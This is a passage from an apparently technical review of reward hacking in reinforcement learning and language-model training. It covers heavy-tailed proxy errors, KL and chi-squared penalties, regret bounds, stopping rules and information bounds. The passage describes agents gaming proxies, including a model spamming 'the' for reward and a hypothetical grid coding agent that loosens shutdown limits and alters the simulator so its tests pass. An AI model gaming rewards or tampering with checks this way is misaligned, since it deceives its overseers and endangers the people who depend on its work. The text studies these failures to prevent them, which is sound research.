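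Suppose that under the base policy a score exceeds t with probability 1/t², for t of at least 1. Scores above 10,000 then occur once in 100 million answers. Now make them occur once in 1,000 answers and scale down everything else to make room. Each of these answers scores more than 10,000, so the mean rises by at least 10. It actually rises by about 20, because scores above 10,000 average 20,000 under this law. The KL divergence is

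0.001 × ln(0.001 / 0.00000001) + 0.999 × ln(0.999 / 0.99999999) ≈ 0.0105.

The first term, about 0.0115, is the cost of making the rare answers 100,000 times as common. The second is slightly negative because all the other answers become a little less common. Divergences with natural logarithms are in units called *nats*, so the cost is about 0.01 nats. It keeps shrinking if the policy moves fewer answers to more extreme scores:

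| Scores above | Chance under the base policy | New chance | Rise in mean score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 20 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 0.0105 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹² | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 0.00015 |

The trick works because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of an event's rarity. In a heavy-tailed distribution, scores grow faster than that logarithm, so a policy can raise the mean a lot with little KL divergence. In a light-tailed distribution such as the exponential with mean 1, a score of 10,000 has a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, whose logarithm has the same magnitude as the score. Raising the mean by 10 then requires a KL divergence of at least 7.6 nats, however the policy does it. Theorem 2 states generally that for a light-tailed distribution, a limit on the KL divergence also limits the mean, and the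 possible gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

Theorem 3 extends Theorem 1 to language models. It assumes that each action has only one possible result, as when a token is added to a text, and that the reward depends only on the finished text. The proof constructs a new distribution over texts by raising the probability of every high-scoring text by the same factor. It then defines a policy that chooses each token with its probability under the new distribution, given the text so far. This policy generates texts with exactly the new distribution, and its average divergence per token is no larger than the divergence between the new and original distributions of whole texts.

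Theorem 2 also applies to the true reward, so if the true reward is light-tailed and the KL divergence is close to zero, the average true reward must stay close to the base policy's. Together, the theorems imply that some policies have an enormous proxy reward, almost no KL divergence, and no more true reward than before training. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. The name refers to a failure to improve on the base policy, not to the unlimited harm in the theorems of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell or of El-Mhamdi and Hoang.

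Optimizing the proxy works much better if the error is independent of the true reward and both are light-tailed. By Theorem 4, if the true reward also has no upper limit, the best policy's true reward grows without limit as the penalty's strength β goes to zero. The best policy multiplies each answer's base probability by e^(proxy/β), which equals e^(true/β) × e^(error/β). Because the error is independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of the true reward, so the designer gets the same true reward as from optimizing it directly at the same β.

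This argument requires a best policy to exist for every β, but some light-tailed errors prevent that. If the true reward is a standard normal and the error is exponential with mean 1, the average proxy reward grows without bound as β falls to 1. At β = 1.01, the error averages 101, while the true reward averages 0.99. The theorem therefore needs errors with tails lighter than any exponential, a stronger condition than the one it states.

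Theorems 5 and 6 give the exact conditions for the two threshold-selection results from the discussion of regressional error. Under Theorem 5, the gain from selection shrinks to zero when the error is independent of the true value and has a tail heavier than the true value's by a factor of more than x. This is why the exponents in the power-law case above have to differ by more than 1. Under Theorem 6, the average true value grows without limit when the error is independent and has a tail so light that errors above t + 1 become vanishingly rare compared with errors above t as t grows. To reach a given high score, a candidate with a true value one unit higher needs an error one unit smaller. With such a light tail, the smaller error becomes overwhelmingly more likely as the score rises.

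### From existence to training

Theorem 3 proves only that the policies it describes exist, so training may never find them. Kwa and colleagues write that the outcome depends on the dynamics of reinforcement learning. They think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL divergence both grow, in which case the true reward might grow too. They are more pessimistic about the common practice of adjusting β to hold the divergence near a target. Once the proxy reward is large, they argue, a policy gains more by giving up quality than by hacking less often. They support this with an informal model of quality, how often the policy hacks and how severely, but do not prove it.

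Their reinforcement learning experiment shows that the failure can happen when the error is deliberately made heavy-tailed. They trained Pythia 1B, a small open language model, using a reward model's score as the true reward. The proxy reward was that score plus a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The algorithm adjusted the penalty to keep the divergence near 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later, its answers consisted almost entirely of "the", and the proxy reward passed one billion. The researchers did not clip the rewards (cut off extreme values), and they note that clipping would have prevented the result.

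A bounded reward cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, and a model with a limited text length can produce only finitely many answers. These limits help little if the bound is very high. In the example with probability 1/t², if every score is capped at 10,000, a policy can still raise its average score by 10 with a KL divergence of about 0.01 nats. With a cap of 100, the same gain requires about 0.6 nats. Capping is a drawback when extreme outcomes really matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose reward would not reflect the full size of very large gains or losses if its designers clipped its profits. Penalties other than KL may also help.

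### What measurements of the tails show

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and one called Starling 7B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for the Llama text looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with a tail heavier than a normal distribution's.

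A sample of 16,000 answers has only about a 0.02% chance of including a one-in-100-million answer, and catastrophic Goodhart depends on answers that rare. So the researchers also searched directly for high-scoring inputs, using a method for finding text that defeats a model's safeguards. The best input was so improbable under Llama that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The theorem's mechanism is the opposite, a large gain in reward for a small divergence. However, the researchers point out that a stronger search might find something worse.

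The measurements are also of the proxy score, not its error, because nobody had the true reward for these answers. A light-tailed proxy makes a light-tailed error likely but does not show that the error is independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues suspect it is not, because independent, light-tailed errors would not explain the decline in true reward that Gao and colleagues observed.

Later work has mostly found light tails as well. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports that common open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on prompts like those in their training data, so its experiments had to create heavy tails artificially.

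Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, shows why such estimates need care. Zhou measured the toxicity of text from four language models and estimated the *tail index* of the scores, which is positive for power-law tails and zero for exponential ones. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's input seemed to change the index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The estimated index was also 0.9 to 1.2 for scores that could not exceed 1, which would mean very heavy tails. After Zhou converted the scores to an unbounded scale, the indices were close to zero or slightly negative. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 takes at least 31,400 prompts per model.

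Zhou points out that Kwa and colleagues neither fitted a standard tail model nor checked whether their estimates were stable. But the false alarms in his own study were apparent heavy tails or differences that did not exist. His results therefore cast more doubt on claims of heavy tails than on the finding that reward models are light-tailed.

Tasks with checkable answers allow a more direct test, because the researcher knows which high-scoring answers are wrong. Gui and colleagues used public data with 32 answers per prompt, covering five tasks, four base policies and a range of reward models. The top-ranked answers were rarely worse than average, and all the cases where they were worse involved code generation.

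They also generated 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics benchmarks. With four reward models, they found no reliable decline in correctness as N grew, as long as the reward model was given both the question and the answer. When one of the models was given only the answer, correctness on one benchmark peaked at best-of-4 and was about 6 percentage points lower at best-of-256.

We can infer little from these results about much larger N. Best-of-N rarely returns an answer whose score is much rarer than 1 in N, so a defect that affects only the top 1 in 10,000 answers can change the success rate at N = 32 by at most about 0.3 percentage points. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, an error with a moderately heavy tail caused no decline up to N = 512, although their theorem guarantees one at large enough N. They conclude that no finite set of answers can certify that selection stays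 safe when N is larger than the set.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw a stronger conclusion from the same theorems. They argue that the strong form is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI under continued optimization, because a proxy for complex human preferences leaves many dimensions unconstrained and the error can grow along any of them. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimize. They also accept that nobody can observe the error's tail, because nobody can write down the true goal.

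The second point undermines the first. If the tail is unobservable, the theorems cannot establish which form applies, and the available measurements suggest light tails. But those measurements cover how reward models score answers, while Maier and colleagues are concerned with how well whole trained systems serve people, and the errors there could have quite different tails.

Heavy tails could arise from feedback between a system and its users. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommender system whose suggestions gradually change what the user asks for. The proxy underestimates this effect. Over 100,000 randomly drawn versions of the algorithm, the proxy has a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. The best version has a satisfaction score of 56,539, while the version with the highest proxy score has a satisfaction score of 986. The errors appear to be heavy-tailed, but El-Mhamdi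 and Hoang do not regard this simple example as compelling evidence that the law applies in practice.

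## If the learned reward is nearly right, how much can be lost?

A designer who knew that the proxy was close to the true reward for every policy would not need to worry about how the errors are distributed. Suppose the proxy return and the true return of every policy differ by at most e. Let P be the policy with the highest proxy return and T the one with the highest true return. Then

true return of T ≤ proxy return of T + e ≤ proxy return of P + e ≤ true return of P + 2e.

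If every policy's proxy return is within e of its true return, the regret from optimizing the proxy is bounded. T is a policy with the highest true return, and P is the policy the optimizer chooses because no other has a higher proxy return. T's true return is at most e above its proxy return, which is no higher than P's proxy return, which is at most e above P's true return. The regret is therefore at most 2e. This limit can be reached. If T has a true return of 10 and P has 9, an e of 0.5 allows both to have a proxy return of 9.5, and the optimizer may then choose P.

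If the learned and true reward functions differ by at most c at every step, the returns differ by at most c/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With c = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the returns differ by at most 1, so a policy that is optimal for the learned reward has a regret of at most 2 under the true reward. This guarantee is useful if rewards lie between 0 and 1, because returns can then reach 100.

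However, e must cover every policy. Laidlaw and colleagues find that in many realistic cases the proxy and the true reward differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. In one of their examples, a traffic simulator, a few automated cars help regulate traffic where an on-ramp joins a highway. The true reward is a short average commute, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. An automated car can raise the average speed by stopping permanently on the ramp, which keeps the highway clear. The cars behind it then wait forever, so no finite e covers that policy.

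### Training error covers only the training data

Developers usually measure a reward model's error on answers written by the base policy, but the 2e guarantee depends on the error on answers the optimized policy will write. Wang and colleagues describe how strong optimization pushes a policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data.

Suppose a model answers a single question. The base policy gives a good answer 50% of the time, a poor answer 49.9% of the time, and an exploit, meaning text that the reward model overrates, 0.1% of the time. The true reward is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a poor answer or an exploit. The reward model scores good and poor answers correctly but gives the exploit a 2.

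The average error is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002. The policy with the highest proxy return writes the exploit every time, and its regret is 1, the largest possible. Using the average error as e would wrongly give a maximum loss of 0.004.

A low enough average error would have prevented this. To rank the exploit above a good answer, the reward model must get the difference between their rewards wrong by at least 1. The error that does this while adding the least to the average is scoring the exploit 1 too high, which adds 0.001, so an average error below 0.001 rules out the mistake. More generally, if every possible answer makes up at least a share p of the training data, an average error of ε means that no single answer's error exceeds ε/p, so the 2e guarantee holds with e = ε/p.

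Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low expected error in the learned reward guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret. A distribution is unsafe when some bad behaviour is rarer in the data than the average error that the developers accept.

Developers cannot fix this by choosing the data more carefully, because if there are a million distinct kinds of bad answer, at least one makes up no more than a millionth of any data set. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens, so p is at most 10⁻⁴⁷⁰ and ε/p is useless as a limit.

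Fluri and colleagues also show that similar problems persist when developers penalize the policy for straying from a reference policy, as with the KL penalty. In the example, suppose the exploit occurs in one in a million of the reference policy's answers and β = 0.1. If the reward model overrates the exploit by 2.8, the policy that is best under the penalty writes it more than 99% of the time, even though the average error on the reference policy's answers is only about 0.000003. If the exploit were ten times rarer, it would contribute about a tenth as much to the average error, but the overrating needed to overcome the penalty would grow by only β × ln 10, or 0.23.

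### Correlation under the base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues allow the proxy to be badly wrong in places. By their definition, hacking occurs when the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation r on the base policy's behaviour, but optimizing the proxy lowers the true return below the base policy's.

The correlation requirement excludes functions that were never sensible proxies. Optimizing the negative of the true reward lowers the true return, but Laidlaw and colleagues' definition does not count this as reward hacking. It also excludes the proxy in this report's first coding example, which rewards masking a fault more than repairing it. With only two actions, that proxy has a correlation of −1 with the true reward.

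A well-trained reward model meets the requirement. If its mean squared error under the base policy is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, then r is at least 1 − ε. In the exploit example, the mean squared error is 0.004 and the variance is 0.25, so r is at least 0.984 (its exact value is 0.992). The worst possible result can still occur with a correlation this high, because the correlation, like the mean squared error, describes only the base policy's answers.

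Theorem 5.1 adds a measure of how far the new policy has moved. For each state and action, divide the new policy's visit count by the base policy's, with both sets of counts scaled to add up to 1. The *chi-squared divergence*, written χ², is the average of this ratio over what the new policy does, minus 1. The theorem states that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

Each gain is measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. The proof has four steps.

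1. Rescale both rewards so that under the base policy each has mean 0 and variance 1. Call them Z (true) and Y (proxy). The average of their product is then r.
2. Under the base policy, the difference Y − rZ has mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r².
3. The average of Y − rZ under the new policy is the sum, over states and actions, of Y − rZ times the change in the visit count. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most √(1 − r²) × √χ².
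4. The average of Y under the new policy is the proxy gain, and the average of Z is the true gain. Rearranging gives the theorem.

For the exploit example, the results are:

| Policy | Proxy gain | χ² | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always good | 0.99 | 1 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 98% good, 2% exploit | 1.03 | 1.3 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Always exploit | 2.98 | 999 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

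The policy that maximizes the guaranteed gain is close to the middle row. It gives a good answer 98% of the time, compared with 50% for the base policy, and still writes the exploit 2% of the time. With a KL penalty instead, the best choice of β gives about 92% good answers, and β = 0.1 gives 98% exploits. The exploit is 1,000 times as common under "always exploit" as under the base policy, so the KL divergence between them is ln 1,000, or 6.9, and the chi-squared divergence is 999.

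To calculate the bound, a designer needs the divergence, the two standard deviations and r, which has to be estimated from a sample of judged answers. A sample of 500 answers has a 61% chance of containing no exploit. The estimated r would then be 1, as if the proxy were perfect, and the formula would give a penalty of zero.

Even with an exact r, the guarantee only compares the new policy with the base policy, so it doesn't show that regret is small unless the base policy is already close to optimal. If the new policy does something the base policy never does, the divergence is infinite. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for any r between 0 and 1, there is an environment where some policy improves both the proxy and the true return, but the bound is not positive for any policy. A designer who maximizes the bound there stays with the base policy. The bound also requires the proxy to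 have finite variance under the base policy, which rules out the 1/t² law from the discussion of heavy tails.

### How quickly the guarantee runs out

Best-of-N selection is a simple test of the bound because its chi-squared divergence is (N − 1)²/(2N − 1), which depends only on N. The table gives the gain in true reward that the bound guarantees, in standard deviations, when proxy scores under the base policy are normal.

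| N | χ² | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 7.3 | −0.23 | 0.66 | 1.40 |
| 64 | 31 | −2.36 | −0.10 | 1.57 |
| 1,000 | 499 | −18 | −7.2 | 0.09 |

With a correlation of 0.9, the bound stops guaranteeing a gain before N reaches 64. At N = 1,000 it allows a loss of 7.2 standard deviations, whereas the same selection would gain 2.9 standard deviations if the true reward and the proxy were jointly normal. The bound is so low because it must cover every true reward with the given correlation, including one that is very low where the proxy is highest.

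*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) replaces the bound with a sharper one:

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

For N = 16 and r = 0.9, this gives 0.70 instead of 0.66. The sharper formula guarantees a larger improvement, but only where the original already guarantees one, because both are positive exactly when the proxy gain exceeds √((1 − r²) × χ²).

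*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) cites a worst-case result in which the regret of best-of-N grows at least in proportion to the reward model's error times √N, ignoring logarithmic factors. The selected answer outscores a fresh answer from the base policy with probability N/(N + 1), which is 99.9% for N = 1,000, but this win rate doesn't measure the loss because the reward model does the scoring. The paper proposes a randomized form of selection. With this method, if the errors are normally distributed, the average error of the selected answers stays finite as N grows, but the win rate never reaches 100%.

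### Why count visits instead of actions

The usual penalty in language model training compares action probabilities, not visit counts. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any such penalty based on a standard family of divergences, which includes KL and chi-squared, there is an environment with a correlated proxy in which a policy improves the penalized objective but lowers the true return.

The construction relies on small policy changes that add up over time. Suppose a system starts in a safe state and can move permanently to a harmful one. The discount factor is 0.99. The base policy makes the move with probability 1% at each step, and a new policy makes it with probability 2%. The KL divergence between the two policies' action distributions is 0.004 in the safe state and zero in the harmful state. But the share of discounted time in the harmful state rises from 50% to 66%. With γ = 0.999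 and probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2%, the KL divergence in the safe state falls to 0.0004, while the shift in time spent stays about the same. A penalty on the difference in visit counts measures that shift directly.

When a language model writes one answer to one prompt, the divergence between answer probabilities equals the divergence between visit counts, because the prompt does not depend on the policy. This also holds for the KL divergence when each token is a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two divergences to differ once developers train agents over long conversations or with tools, because other people and programs then influence which states come next.

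### What the penalty achieved in experiments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five settings where optimizing the proxy alone leads to reward hacking. The first four were the traffic simulator, a pandemic simulator whose proxy omits the political damage from lockdowns, an insulin controller whose proxy favours cheap treatment, and a grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. The robot's proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears watered. The fifth was a language model trained against a small reward model, with a much larger reward model serving as the true reward. The table shows the median true return over five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

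| Setting | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL on actions | χ² on visit counts | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

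The visit-count penalty made a large difference for insulin, where the KL penalty on actions did no better than the base policy. It made only a small difference for the language model. The gap there, between 16.81 and 16.94, is less than the standard deviation across the KL runs (0.27) but more than that across the chi-squared runs (0.07). The difference in reliability was more noticeable. When another language model judged the trained models' answers against the base policy's, one of the five KL runs won only 12% of comparisons, while every chi-squared run won at least 52%. In the pandemic simulator, a KL penalty on visit counts did better than chi-squared, reaching −10.24.

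Every figure for a penalized policy in the table uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true return. A designer who cannot measure the true return cannot choose the strength this way. In the traffic simulator, a chi-squared penalty a quarter as strong as the best one gave a true return of −54.35, almost as bad as no penalty.

The theorem's recommended penalty strength is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. In all four simulators, the strength used for the chi-squared figure in the table was 0.2 standard deviations, which is the formula's value for a correlation r of 0.98. The experiments therefore support the form of the penalty more than the claim that a designer could set its strength without knowing the true reward.

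### Stopping before the turn

In the geometric picture of Karwowski and colleagues, the true return may start to fall when the optimizer turns after hitting a face of the shape formed by all visit counts. It can fall along that face only if the angle between the true and proxy rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to the face. The second angle shrinks as optimization continues, which makes a fall more likely.

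In the example with three actions, the true reward is 2 for a repair, 1 for an easy test and 0 for doing nothing, and the proxy gives 1, 2 and 0. The angle between the two rewards is 60°. The angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to the "no idle steps" face is 30°, so the true return can fall there, and it did fall from 13.3 to 10.

Their Theorem 1 turns this into a stopping rule. Suppose a designer knows that the angle between the rewards is at most θ. Each stage of training changes the visit counts in some direction. If the proxy lies within 90° − θ of that direction, then any true reward within θ of the proxy lies within 90° of it, so the true return cannot fall. In terms of quantities that the designer can calculate, the stage is safe if

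proxy gain / distance moved ≥ sin θ × length of the proxy.

The distance is the straight-line distance between the two sets of visit counts, and the length is the proxy's length after removing the parts that cannot affect how policies rank. The rule is to stop before the first stage that fails the test. (The inequality in the paper's printed pseudocode is reversed.) If the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases during training, as in steepest ascent, this rule gives the best worst-case result along the path.

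For the coding agent, the proxy's length is 1.41, so with θ = 60° the threshold is 1.22. In the first stage, the agent replaces idle steps with tests. The proxy return rises by 6.67 over a distance of 4.71, a rate of 1.41, which is above the threshold, so the stage is safe. In the second stage, the agent replaces repairs with tests, and the rate is 0.71, which is below the threshold. The rule therefore stops training at a true return of 13.3, the highest point on the path.

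A designer who wrongly believed the angle was at most 25° would use a threshold of 0.60, continue to the end, and get 10. If the proxy had been exactly right, a designer with a cautious θ of 60° would still stop at the same point and give up 3.3 of a possible 20.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on the 30,400 proxies they had used to estimate that the true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented every fall, as the theorem implies when the angle is known. But the average loss of true reward was 10% in randomly generated environments, about 20% in trees, about 30% in ordinary grids and 44% in grids with a cliff. In four cases out of five there was no fall to prevent, so the rule could only reduce the true reward. They recommend it where avoiding a fall is essential.

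The paper also bounds the regret that remains after stopping, by subtracting the progress already made from the largest possible difference between two policies. In the coding example, the bound is 16.7, while the actual regret is 6.7 and the maximum is 20. Calculating the bound exactly requires the *diameter* of the set of visit counts, which is the largest distance between any two policies. The paper suggests a simple estimate of the diameter, 2/(1 − γ), but this raises the bound to 25, which is above the maximum regret.

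The stopping rule requires visit counts, which a designer can estimate by running the policy many times, though this may take a lot of resources and give noisy estimates. It also requires the angle θ, which Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating from expert judgements or the amount of training data. Either way, the designer faces the same difficulty as with the correlation r, because an error that the sample misses makes the proxy look closer to the true reward than it is. If the true angle exceeds θ, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

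One proposal for future work is to design algorithms that detect when uncertainty about the true reward begins to matter and then collect more information. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* presents a related algorithm, which starts from a flawed proxy and corrects it using human preferences between pairs of behaviours. The paper proves a high-probability bound on the algorithm's expected regret. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so feedback only has to determine the weights. If people care about something that none of the features records, feedback within that model cannot reveal it, and the bound does not apply.

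## How much information would a safe objective need?

People can correct a flawed proxy by giving feedback, but each answer conveys only limited information about what they want. Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on the information a designer must supply before a very capable agent can safely optimize a fixed proxy. In their model, this bound can be millions of bits or far more, but its size depends largely on a few assumptions.

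### Two baselines

An agent chooses a policy, and the environment turns it into an *outcome*, a complete record of what happens. The true reward and the proxy both depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about. Marklund and colleagues call such rewards *consequentialist*. The designer chooses the proxy before the agent learns how the environment works. The agent then learns this perfectly and picks the policy with the highest average proxy reward.

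The *contemporary value* is the best average true reward a policy can earn when it is chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the true reward. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network. It falls over and lies there, leaving the world much as it was.

The *primordial value* is the best average true reward from competently pursuing a goal that contains no information about what people want. Suppose, for example, that a superintelligent robot maximizes the score that a random neural network gives to its camera images. It would rearrange the world into whatever scores highest, which would probably ruin most things people value.

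A *catastrophe* is an average true reward below some threshold between these two values. For a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software, the contemporary value is that of the grid as people run it now. Random edits would rarely get past review, but a very capable agent rewarded for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests could loosen the sensor limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer can rule out any one such trick after noticing it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many to list in advance.

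### The bound

Theorem 1 measures information in bits. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a message of fixed length must have at least as many bits as the information it conveys. If the agent's average true reward is at least the threshold T, then

information in the proxy about the true reward ≥ KL(T, B) / p.

Here p is the *attainability* of the most attainable outcome, meaning the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a fully informed agent could produce it. B is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward under that same arbitrary goal. KL(T, B) is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability T and one that does so with probability B:

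KL(T, B) = T × log₂(T/B) + (1 − T) × log₂((1 − T)/(1 − B)).

Marklund and colleagues prove a special case that shows where both factors come from. Suppose each outcome in an endless list has a 1% chance of being safe, with a true reward of 1, and is otherwise unsafe, with a true reward of 0. Each outcome also has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable by the agent, and all these chances are independent. Each policy leads to one attainable outcome, and 60% of policies lead to a safe one. The contemporary value is then 0.6 and the primordial value is 0.01. Suppose the threshold is 0.5.

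1. Give every outcome a random label from 1 to 1,000,000, then draw one label and let the agent attain exactly the outcomes that carry it. Each outcome is still attainable with probability one in a million, so this describes the same world.
2. The agent picks the attainable outcome with the highest proxy reward. The proxy therefore has one favourite outcome for each label, and the agent's average true reward is the average chance that a favourite is safe.
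3. Without information, a favourite is safe 1% of the time. To raise that chance to v, the proxy must carry at least KL(v, 0.01) bits about the outcomes with that label.
4. True rewards under different labels are independent, so these amounts add up.
5. The KL divergence is convex, so for a given average chance the total is smallest when every favourite has the same chance of being safe. The total is therefore at least 1,000,000 × KL(0.5, 0.01).

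KL(0.5, 0.01) is 0.5 × log₂ 50 + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or 2.33 bits, so the proxy needs at least 2.33 million bits. Naming one safe outcome takes few bits, but the agent probably cannot attain it, so the designer has to supply a contingency plan that covers enough safe outcomes that the agent can reach one of them.

The general proof ranks outcomes by proxy reward instead of labelling them. No outcome can be reached with an average probability above p, so the agent's choices must spread over at least 1/p outcomes, and enough of these must be good. The half standard deviation in B allows for negative rewards. In the special case, it raises B from 0.01 to 0.06, which weakens the bound to 1.08 million bits.

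The bound is fairly close to what a designer would need in this world. If the designer lists about 693,000 safe outcomes, the agent has an even chance of being able to attain at least one. Recording how far each outcome is from the previous one on the list takes about 8 bits, so the whole list takes about 5.6 million bits.

### From millions of bits to terabytes

Each yes-or-no comparison conveys at most one bit, so at least 2.33 million comparisons are needed. If labellers choose the better of two outcomes only 73% of the time, each comparison conveys at most 0.16 bits, and the minimum rises to about 14.6 million. That is a lot of human judgement but not an impossible amount, and 2.33 million bits take up less than 300 kilobytes.

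With the threshold still at 0.5, the special case gives these bounds:

| Share of outcomes that are safe | Attainability 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 208 bits | 208,000 bits | 208 million bits |
| 1% | 2,330 bits | 2.33 million bits | 2.33 billion bits |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,970 bits | 8.97 million bits | 8.97 billion bits |

The bound becomes a thousand times larger when attainability is a thousand times smaller, but it only about quadruples when safe outcomes are 10,000 times rarer, going from 1% to one in a million.

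Marklund and colleagues consider much larger figures. For the coding agent, an outcome is a whole future of prompts, data and logs, which they suggest might take terabytes to specify. A contingency plan with millions or billions of outcomes would then take millions or billions of terabytes.

However, the theorem counts the bits needed to point to a safe outcome, not the length of the outcome itself. If 1% of outcomes are safe, a designer can point to a safe one with about 8 bits by giving its position on an agreed list, no matter how long the outcome is. Pointing to a safe outcome takes a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, only if about one outcome in 2 to the power of 8 trillion is safe.

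Safe outcomes could still be very rare. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, a follow-up by the same three researchers, uses the example of a world in the computer game Minecraft with a billion cells, each of which can hold about 440 kinds of block. Suppose a world is acceptable only if a million particular cells hold the right blocks. Specifying those blocks takes 8.8 million bits, and at an attainability of one in a million the bound is about half a terabyte. The real figure would be lower, since people would accept many different arrangements of blocks. Nobody has measured how rare safe outcomes are for a real agent, and the theorem doesn't provide that number, so the half-terabyte figure depends on a guess.

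### Rewards that have nothing to do with one another

Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one future is terrible reveals nothing about another that differs from it by a single log entry. This assumption doesn't hold for any real reward model, since it can score a new answer only by generalizing from others.

Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same true reward, and rewards are independent between groups. The bound has the same form, but p is now the probability that the agent can reach at least one outcome in the most attainable group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this would hardly help the designer of the coding agent. If similar outcomes are attainable in the same environments, an agent that cannot reach one outcome in a group cannot reach the others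 either, so p stays as small as before.

That argument takes an extreme case. Suppose each group in the example contains a million outcomes. If the agent can attain either all the outcomes in a group or none of them, the bound remains 2.33 million bits. If each outcome is instead attainable independently with probability one in a million, the agent can attain at least one outcome in a given group 63% of the time, and the bound falls to less than 4 bits.

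Which case is closer to practice depends on why outcomes are unattainable. A particular future may be unattainable only because the agent cannot control exactly what users type, a detail nobody cares about. Grouping outcomes then removes most of the difficulty. The bound remains large only if a designer cannot foresee which kinds of safe outcome will be possible. However, Theorem 2 assumes the agent is given the correct groups, while a real reward model has to learn them.

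The theorem also requires that knowing which outcomes are attainable reveals nothing about which are good. This condition makes competent pursuit of an arbitrary goal no better than drawing at random from all outcomes. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, the most direct published response to the paper, calls this random baseline problematic because it relies on non-obvious facts about the environment. It also says that an early version of the paper used this baseline.

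The follow-up replaces the primordial value with the *orthogonal value*, which is the value of a course of events that is independent of human preferences and as simple as possible to describe in a programming language. It also changes the other baseline to the value with no agent deployed. Performance is catastrophic to degree η if it has fallen at least a fraction η of the way from the no-agent value to the orthogonal value. In one small grid example these values are about 7.8 and 0, so any result of 3.9 or below is catastrophic to degree 0.5. The new definition is easier to defend, but it would not change the special case, because any outcome picked there without regard to human preferences is safe 1% of the time, which is also the primordial value.

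### A perfect optimizer

The agent in Theorem 1 considers every policy and knows exactly what each would lead to. One mistake in the proxy can be enough to make such an agent cause a disaster. Cross and colleagues show this in a finite world in which people regard no state as perfect. In their example of a railway junction, the best state, with both trains going straight, is worth 0.9 and a crash is worth 0. If a proxy is right about the other three states but gives the crash a 1, any sufficiently strong optimizer will crash the trains. Their theorem establishes that such a proxy exists, whereas Theorem 1 concerns the average result when a proxy carries too little information.

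Theorem 1 also depends on what the agent does when it is indifferent. A proxy that gives every outcome the same reward carries no information. If an indifferent agent took the first policy on a fixed list, it would earn 0.6 on average in the special case, and the theorem would be false. Marklund and colleagues instead assume that it takes the first attainable result on a list of results, which is safe only 1% of the time. This assumption has some justification, because tiny random differences between the rewards would break the ties and a perfect optimizer would act on them.

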